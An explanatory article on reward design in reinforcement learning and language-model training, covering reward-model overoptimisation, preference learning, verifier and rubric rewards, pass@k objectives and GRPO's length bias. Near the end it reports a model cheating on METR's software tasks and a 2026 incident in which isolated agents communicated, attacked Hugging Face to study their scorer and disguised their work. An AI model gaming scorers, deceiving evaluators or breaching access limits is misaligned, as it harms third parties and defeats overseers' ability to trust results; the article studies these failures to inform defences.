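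Researchers disagree about whether the decline is inevitable. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says the decline is inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among finished answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reads the study behind this claim as describing four possible curves, one of which only rises. A simple case supports the second reading. If a reward model scores every answer exactly 1 point too high, it still ranks them perfectly, and optimising against it does no harm, however far it goes. Random errors needn't cause a decline either. Gao and colleagues show that if true rewards and errors are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, half of every gain in the score is a gain in true reward. Quality falls only if the errors favour the behaviour that optimisation finds, as they do for the poor answer in the table.

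### What can designers do about it?

Designers can't detect a score's errors from the score alone, so they need another measure of quality. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends checking how well the score agrees with independent judgements on a fixed set of examples before and after optimising. If the agreement weakens while the average score rises, the original evidence for trusting the score no longer holds. This check requires judgements that the optimisation hasn't influenced, which can be expensive or slow to arrive.

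Another remedy is to train several reward models and distrust answers to which they give different scores. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes such ensembles as a practical direction. They can catch errors caused by too little data, because the models score unfamiliar answers differently. But if all the models learned from people who overlooked the same fault, they will all give the same wrong score. *Rubric Dropout* applies a similar idea to lists of criteria by leaving some out during training.

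Fresh comparisons address the cause more directly because they show people the behaviour that currently scores highest. A person would immediately notice an error like the endless Pong rallies in Christiano and colleagues' experiments, but people can't correct errors they can't see.

### Errors and disagreements among the judges

The robots in the 2017 experiments originally lost points for using large forces at their joints. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because a person watching a video can't see those forces. This was reasonable for their tests, but the people training a care robot's reward model wouldn't be able to see how hard the robot presses. A force sensor and a hand-written penalty would work better.

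People also make careless errors. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random, so their model never predicted a choice with more than 95% confidence. In the Atari games, a set of human answers was often about as useful as a set of perfect answers 40% smaller. This may be partly because the contractors answered inconsistently and worked at an uneven pace. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a survey by Casper and colleagues that treats scarce feedback and inconsistent, non-expert judges as fundamental limits of the method rather than engineering defects.

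Instructions can also change people's judgements. The contractors who compared clips of the four-legged Ant robot were told to prefer those in which it was "standing upright", and the robot learned faster from their answers than from perfect comparisons based on the true reward. The instruction served as the kind of hint that designers add to written rewards.

A single reward model can't distinguish disagreement between people from error. Suppose 60% of people prefer an assertive taxi and 40% a cautious one. The model fits a difference in reward of $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$, exactly as it would for one person who chose the assertive taxi 60% of the time. An agent that maximises this reward always drives assertively, so 40% of the passengers never get the driving style they prefer.

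With three options, the pooled answers may not form a consistent ranking. Suppose three people rank the routes A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three routes the same reward and predicts every choice with probability 0.5, although each pair has a clear majority. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, relates such problems to theorems in social choice, which show that no method of combining preferences can satisfy every reasonable standard of fairness. He adds that people's preferences also drift, even during a long labelling session, and can depend on how the screen presents the options.

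### From tuning weights to learning them

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* tests whether comparisons between clips can help set the weights in a reward. The comparisons serve first as feedback for people who tune the weights, and then as training data for a program that learns them. Both parts use the task of landing a simulated spacecraft on a pad, with a reward that has eight weights. One author compared 148 pairs of clips to represent the expert's preferences.

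Eleven practitioners tuned the weights. All of them could see how their current weights scored 15 of the pairs. Six also saw the alignment coefficient between their reward and the expert's choices. Agents trained on these six practitioners' final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five. The participants who saw the coefficient also rated their workload about 30% lower.

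The difference is statistically significant ($p = 0.042$) but comes from very few participants. With five participants, an average of 0.20 and a standard error of 0.20 can occur only if one reward succeeded nearly every time and the other four nearly never. If one more reward in that group had succeeded as often, the average would have doubled. Participants changed the weights 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it, so it saved them little effort.

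In the second part, a program learned the weights by maximising a smooth version of the coefficient, Soft-TAC:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \tanh\big(\alpha\,(G(\tau_1) - G(\tau_2))\big)\big]$$

Here $G$ is the return of a run, $y$ is 1 if the expert prefers the first run and -1 otherwise, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the curve rises. Soft-TAC differs from the Bradley-Terry loss mainly when the model badly mispredicts the expert's preference. If the returns differ by 5 in the wrong direction, the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to that difference has a magnitude of about 0.99. Under Soft-TAC with $\alpha = 1$, the magnitude is only about 0.0002, so that preference has little effect on training.

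| Reward | Successful landings |
|---|---|
| Tuned by hand, without the coefficient | 20% |
| Tuned by hand, with the coefficient | 63% |
| Learned with the Bradley-Terry loss | 50% |
| Learned with Soft-TAC | 70% |
| The simulator's own reward | 100% |

The gap between the two learned rewards could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.29$). Soft-TAC was clearly better only than the weights that people had tuned without the coefficient. The comparison still favours learning, because 148 answers from one person replaced dozens of rounds of adjustment. But a well-designed written reward did better than either learned reward. The same was true in two other simulated tasks, where the learned rewards came from ratings by six or seven people. On the one-legged Hopper, agents scored about 1,011 with Soft-TAC and 991 with Bradley-Terry, against 2,540 with the true reward.

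Soft-TAC had a larger advantage in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. Averaged over 552 cars, its agents took 270.7 seconds per lap, compared with 277.7 for Bradley-Terry and 276.0 for the default reward. Soft-TAC learned a weight of 7.0 for progress along the track, while Bradley-Terry's weight was only 0.5 because of answers that the model couldn't fit. A program compared the runs and always chose the one with the shorter lap time, so the result shows how well Soft-TAC handles answers that the model can't fit but doesn't test it on human judgement.

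Ignoring such answers is sensible if they are mistakes, but the reward model also ignores them if they come from a minority of people who want something different. The paper leaves reconciling several experts to future work.

### The three routes compared

| | Write the reward | Change how rewards combine | Learn the reward from comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people supply | Features, weights and hints | A formula, and the rewards it applies to | Choices between clips or answers, sometimes with reasons |
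| What it can express | Goals that fit a sum of per-step rewards, or more with a memory | With a memory, almost any function of one run; with special methods, risk and limits too | Differences that people can see; the usual network has the same formal limits as a written reward |
| Typical failure | A missing term or a wrong weight | A sound formula applied to wrong rewards | The score rises while quality falls |
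| How people notice | Arithmetic on whole runs, or a comparison with a person's ranking | Separate checks on the rewards and the formula | New human judgements of the optimised behaviour |
| Main cost | Expert time and repeated training | Larger states or a new algorithm | Human judgements throughout training |

Designers can usually combine written and learned rewards. In the landing task, people wrote the eight features and a program learned the weights. Someone who already has a written reward can treat it as evidence of what they meant, as in inverse reward design, or use comparisons to repair it, which is the aim of *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. Repair makes sense when most of the reward is right, since people then have to judge only the parts that are wrong.

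A learned reward also works with other objectives. The penalty for drifting is one, because it depends on the policy's action probabilities. Cheng and colleagues could train for much longer on the same learned scores by optimising their minimum instead of their sum. *RA-PbRL* (2024) combines comparisons with a measure of risk. It learns one reward for the whole run, which need not be a sum over steps, and the agent chooses its actions based on the run's history. The designer still chooses the measure of risk, because comparisons between individual runs don't show how many bad runs people would accept for a good one.

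## How do these choices appear in the training of language models?

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the question plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the reward usually arrives only when the answer is complete. That reward can come from a reward model trained on human judgements. For mathematics and programming, designers mostly use a program that checks the result, which brings back some of the problems of hand-written rewards.

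### Rewards from tests and answer keys

A verifier is a program that checks a finished answer and returns a score. For a mathematics question, it compares the model's final answer with the correct one. For a programming task, it runs the model's code on tests. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu et al., 2025) uses a typical reward of this kind, which is 1 if the response contains the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. This reward has no reward weights to tune and offers no partial rewards that a model could collect without solving the problem.

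Such a simple reward can improve a model a great deal. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the model Qwen3-1.7B-Base correctly answered 19.2% of the problems in five test sets before training and 42.6% afterwards. Training used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has the model write a group of answers to each question and makes the better ones more likely. These figures come from one training run of one small model. Some gains of this kind also come from the model getting used to the prompt's format. Liu and colleagues found that an untrained Qwen2.5-Math model averaged 38.2% on questions alone and 0.0% when a common template surrounded them.

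Liu and colleagues also argue that a rule-based verifier removes the need to penalise the policy for drifting from its starting point, because an answer key, unlike a reward model, is just as accurate after training as before. This argument is good for questions with one numerical answer but weaker for software, because tests cover only some of what a program does and a capable agent may pass them without doing the task.

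METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task ruled out. METR detected more of this cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, and the estimate depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating.

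| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI also acknowledges instances of cheating in its documentation for the model. The cheating happened during an evaluation, so it doesn't show what the model's training had rewarded. But a training run that relied on the same automatic scores would have reinforced every undetected cheat as a success.

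### Rubrics bring back the weights

Many questions have no answer key. For these, designers can write a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good answer with a weight for each. A language model then judges which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the weighted sum

$$r(x,y) = \sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ is the answer and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that a verifier is the special case with a single criterion.

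Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for naming the likely cause, 3 for telling the patient to see a doctor today and 2 for plain language. An answer that leaves out only the advice to see a doctor gets 7 points, while one that leaves out only the cause gets 5. If the patient's condition is dangerous, the lower-scoring answer is probably better. The designer has to get the weights right, as with the driving rewards, but has to do it for every question.

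Rubrics extend training to tasks that a verifier can't score. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study that used verifiers for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones, and got better results than with either alone. A rubric can also penalise a mathematical solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning, which an answer key would accept. But a model can learn to satisfy the criteria without improving in other ways. In the medical experiment from *Rubric Dropout*, the training score kept rising while the score on an independent test fell.

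Some designers also use reinforcement learning to train the model that judges the answers, so they need another reward function for the judge. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), the judge gets +1 for a correct verdict, -0.3 for rejecting a correct answer, -0.8 for accepting a wrong one and -1 for a badly formatted response. The larger penalty for accepting a wrong answer is meant to make the judge strict.

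The calculation used to find the crash rates implied by driving rewards also shows how strict this judge should be. If the judge thinks an answer is correct with probability $q$, accepting it earns $q - 0.8(1-q)$ on average and rejecting it earns $(1-q) - 0.3q$. These are equal at $q = 1.8/3.1 \approx 0.58$, so a judge that maximises this reward should accept any answer it considers more than about 58% likely to be correct. With equal penalties, the threshold would be 50%. To raise it to 98%, the designers would have to increase the penalty for accepting a wrong answer from 0.8 to about 63.

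### Combining tests with other rewards

A designer may want code that is correct, fast, secure and easy to read. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers to see how researchers combine such aims. The usual method is a weighted sum with fixed weights. One system, PPO-Coder, adds test results to two measures of how closely a program's structure resembles a reference solution's. These measures give the model some guidance when all its programs fail the tests.

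However, adding the rewards together lets one part make up for another. If passing the tests is worth 0.5 and resemblance to the reference is worth up to 1, a program that fails but looks 90% like the reference earns 0.9, while a working program that looks 20% like it earns 0.7. Raising the reward for passing to 1 puts these two programs in the right order, but a model that always writes programs like the failing one still earns 0.9 per program, while a model that passes 40% of the time with no resemblance averages 0.4.

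Masud and colleagues recommend gating the other rewards, so that they count only if the program passes its tests. A failing program then earns 0 whatever it looks like. Posterior-GRPO gates a reward for good reasoning in this way. With gating, however, the model gets no guidance on problems it never solves. Masud and colleagues therefore allow similarity as a hint when test results are too sparse, as long as the tests remain the main reward.

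The survey found few alternatives to fixed sums. Researchers rarely reported putting the parts of the reward on a common scale before adding them, and none of the papers used methods that keep goals separate and look for the best trade-offs between them. Masud and colleagues want authors to report how sensitive their results are to the weights, and to check during training whether the reward still agrees with actual success.

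### Training for the best of several attempts

Designers of language models also change the quantity they optimise. If a verifier is available when people use the model, the model can make several attempts and submit one that passes. The relevant quantity is then pass@$k$, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. This is the expected maximum reward over $k$ separate attempts, whereas the earlier examples took the maximum over the steps of one run.

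If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, all $k$ fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. Therefore

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k, \qquad \frac{d}{dp}\,\text{pass@}k = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

The derivative is the weight that training puts on a small improvement in $p$. Under ordinary training, which maximises the average success rate, this weight is always 1. With $k = 8$, it is about 3.8 for a question the model solves 10% of the time, 0.06 at 50% and less than a millionth at 90%. It is above 1 only for questions the model solves less than about 26% of the time.

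On a single question, both objectives are highest when $p = 1$. They conflict when a model can improve on one question only by getting worse at another. Suppose a specialist model solves one of two questions 90% of the time and never solves the other, while a generalist solves each 30% of the time. The specialist has the higher average, 45% against 30%, but with eight attempts per question it solves only half of the questions, while the generalist solves about 94% on average.

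Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, train for this objective by changing the rewards. (This is a different Tang from the one who developed recursive aggregation.) The new reward for each attempt is the group's maximum reward minus the maximum without that attempt. If the original rewards are 0 or 1, an attempt gets a nonzero reward only when it is the group's sole success. This resembles the rewards that Nägele and colleagues used to turn a maximum over steps into a sum.

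Sole successes are uncommon. With eight attempts, they occur in 38% of groups when $p = 0.1$, but in only 7% when $p = 0.01$ and 3% when $p = 0.5$. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) notes that the method therefore learns nothing from most groups. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, get more information by sampling $n$ attempts, with $n$ larger than $k$, and averaging over every possible subset of $k$. If $c$ of the $n$ attempts are correct, their estimate is

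$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

In the basic version, a correct attempt gets a reward of $k/n$. A wrong one gets $k/n$ multiplied by the chance that $k-1$ other attempts, picked at random, include a correct one. With $n = 16$ and $k = 8$, a single correct attempt gets 0.5 and each wrong one gets 0.23. If eight of the 16 attempts are correct, each correct one still gets 0.5, but each wrong one gets 0.4999. Training then does almost nothing to make correct answers more likely, because eight attempts would nearly always include one anyway.

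### What the new objective gained and lost

The table shows results on new problems after training to maximise either the average success rate or the best of eight attempts. "Several attempts" means 10 for CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, and 16 for the other tasks.

| Task and model | One attempt, average → best of 8 | Several attempts, average → best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
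| Mathematics, Gemma 2 9B | 22.2% → 20.7% | 42.6% → 48.4% |
| Short programs, Llama 3.1 8B | 67.4% → 63.6% | 72.8% → 79.3% |
| CodeContests, Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2% → 20.6% | 35.1% → 41.7% |
| Visual puzzles, Gemma 2 9B | 2.0% → 26.7% | 8.2% → 44.5% |

The CodeContests results come from Tang, Zheng and colleagues, and the rest from Walder and Karkhanis. In the first three rows, the new objective improved results with several attempts but worsened results with one, as the formula suggests. The puzzles, from the easier part of the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark, are an exception. Ordinary training stalled on them, and the model solved only 12% of the training puzzles at least once, compared with 84% under the new objective. Walder and Karkhanis think the new objective made the model explore more, which eventually helped its single attempts too.

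A designer can also change $k$ during training. Walder and Karkhanis trained a model with $k = 8$ for 1,500 steps and then switched to $k = 1$. It did better than an ordinarily trained model when allowed several attempts, and no worse when allowed one. The new objective helps less when a model already solves most of the problems. On standard mathematics problems, Tang, Zheng and colleagues found no clear benefit for a 70-billion-parameter model that already solved about 90% of the training set within four attempts.

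Researchers disagree about whether training for pass@$k$ has to lower the success rate of single attempts. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that this rate improved along with pass@$k$. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains how it can fall. All questions share the same network, so an update that helps with a hard question can harm performance on an easy one, and training for pass@$k$ gives the hard questions more weight. Both results are possible because the amount of interference depends on the questions and the model.

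Ordinary training may have the opposite drawback. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) cites evidence that models trained with verifiers do better on single attempts than the same models before that training, but worse when both get many attempts. Some researchers conclude that training only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already find. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) lists other explanations, including interference between questions and continued training on questions the model already solves. The reversal doesn't always appear. In the Qwen3 experiment, GRPO also raised pass@32 from 62.7% to 69.4%, a smaller gain than on single attempts.

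### Rare false passes gain weight too

All these calculations assume that the verifier is always right. If it accepts 2% of wrong answers and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of eight wrong attempts passes is $1 - 0.98^8 \approx 15\%$. With 100 wrong attempts, it is 87%. If the verifier instead accepts every wrong answer on 2% of questions and none on the rest, the chance stays at 2% however many attempts the model makes.

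False passes matter most on hard questions. If a model solves a question half the time, about 2% of the answers that pass are wrong. If it solves the question 1% of the time, about two thirds of the answers that pass are wrong.

Training for the best of eight makes this worse. If the model can't solve a question but has a trick that passes 2% of the time, a small increase in that pass rate raises the objective $8 \times 0.98^7 \approx 6.9$ times as much as under ordinary training. That factor falls to about 0.06 once the trick works half the time, but a later switch to $k = 1$ would reward the model for making the trick fully reliable. So a schedule that helps a model find rare solutions and then use them consistently would do the same for rare exploits. This follows from the formula, but how often it happens in practice would depend on how many exploits the model can find.

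If no reliable verifier is available when people use the model, there has to be another way to choose among its attempts. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) explains that choosing the answer a reward model scores highest works well when the reward model is accurate, but more attempts don't always improve the result. Majority voting, which chooses the most common answer, is safer against rare exploits but discards rare correct answers. Tang, Zheng and colleagues also trained models for majority voting, by rewarding each answer according to how much it changed the outcome of the vote.

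### An aggregation rule hidden in the code

Designers choose pass@$k$ deliberately, but they can also change an objective without noticing. GRPO starts by comparing each answer's reward $R_i$ with the rewards of the other answers in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

The result, $A_i$, is called the advantage. It is positive for answers that did better than average and negative for the others. The algorithm then raises or lowers the probability of every token in the answer, in proportion to $A_i/|o_i|$, where $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in the answer.

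Liu and colleagues identified the division by length as a mistake. It makes the code take a mean over an answer's tokens instead of a sum. Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of -1, and one has 100 tokens while the other has 1,000. Each token of the short answer gets a push of -0.01, and each token of the long one only -0.001. In effect, the reward for an answer becomes its advantage divided by its length. A model that can't solve a problem can then reduce its penalty by writing more, while a model that can solve it does best with a short answer.

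Researchers had seen answers grow longer during training and often took this as a sign that models were learning to reason more carefully. Liu and colleagues suggest that the division by length caused part of the growth. They found the same division in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm whose published formula doesn't include it. They suspect programmers carried it over from an earlier stage of training, where every text has the same length, so dividing by it is harmless.

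To test this, they trained a small Qwen model with standard GRPO and with a corrected version, Dr. GRPO. Answers grew longer under both at first. They kept growing under standard GRPO after the improvement in reward had slowed, but not under Dr. GRPO, which also led to much shorter wrong answers on the test problems. Accuracy was about the same.

Other researchers think the bias has little effect on accuracy. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that it matters little in GRPO, because right and wrong answers roughly balance each other, but matters more in a related algorithm called GSPO. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) reports the same performance trends with and without the correction. But *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that models trained on both right and wrong answers wrote more than models trained on right answers alone. The evidence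 that the bias makes answers longer is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes them less accurate.

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the objective. If a model solves a question with probability $p$, the standard deviation of its rewards is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This is small for very easy and very hard questions, so they get extra weight. The table compares the weight each rule gives to a small improvement in $p$, assuming large groups for GRPO and MaxRL. MaxRL is a 2026 method that divides by the group's average reward instead of the standard deviation.

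| Rule | Solved 10% of the time | Solved 50% of the time | Solved 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 |
| MaxRL | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Best of 8 | 3.8 | 0.06 | Almost 0 |

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards on each question. A rule with these weights maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ on each question instead of $p$, the probability of a correct answer. There is no obvious reason to want this particular objective. The corrected version of GRPO also removes this division.

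The same division can also cancel out a designer's choice of weights. *EFRame* (2025) warns about groups in which all answers are right or all are wrong. Suppose a designer gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a bonus of 0.01 for a short one, and a group of eight wrong answers contains four short ones. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.005, so the short answers get an advantage of 1 and the long ones get -1. Correct answers also get an advantage of 1 in a group where half the answers are correct and none gets the bonus. The bonus therefore counts as much as correctness in these groups, although the designer meant it to count a hundred times less.

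### Agents that studied their scorer

The most serious published incident occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI's agents were working on a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, began to communicate. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have done this mainly to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

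Many of these agents had impossible tasks, although the people who built the evaluation hadn't intended this. An honest attempt at an impossible task always scores 0, so the only way to score higher is to deceive the scorer. The agents soon had a way to produce the expected answers. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, so they looked for ways to make their work appear legitimate. At least in this case, expecting a stricter check led agents to attempt a more elaborate deception.

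METR based its account on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The investigation gives good evidence of what the agents under investigation did and reasonable evidence of their motives, but it doesn't show which rewards, if any, led to this behaviour. The Decoder, a news site, reports that METR wants independent investigators to look into whether such behaviour comes from particular training runs.

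Controlled experiments are better at separating causes. Cheng and colleagues changed only how the learned scores were combined, taking their minimum instead of their sum, and training no longer collapsed early, so the sum had caused the early collapse. Reward hacking appeared later, but adding known answers prevented it, so it came from gaps in the learned scores.

### What would have prevented each failure?

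Changing the aggregation rule is enough to fix the length bias, because the rewards themselves were correct. Better tests wouldn't have helped, and human judges might have complained about long answers without finding the cause. Changing how rewards are combined also helps when failing programs earn points for resembling correct ones, because a gate prevents those points from making up for a failed test.

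In the medical experiment, the criteria left out part of what the independent test measured. The designers could have collected new human judgements of the highest-scoring answers to find what was missing, and used the independent test to decide when to stop. Reweighting the existing criteria would have helped only if they covered the missing qualities.

Cheating on software tasks calls for a better verifier, such as one the agent can't inspect or alter. Training for average success instead of the best of eight attempts would give rare exploits less weight, but an exploit that always works gets the full score under both. Reviewers can also look at how a model reached its result, but using their findings as a reward is risky. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, because such training would pressure the model to hide its intentions.

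Impossible tasks are harder to deal with because every honest attempt scores 0, so no aggregation rule helps. A designer could give the agent 0.2 points for reporting that a task is impossible. An honest report would then score higher on average than a trick that works less than 20% of the time, but so would giving up on a solvable task where the agent's chance of success is below 20%. The verifier can't distinguish these cases if the designers don't know which tasks are impossible, so a person or a separate program would have to check the agent's claim.
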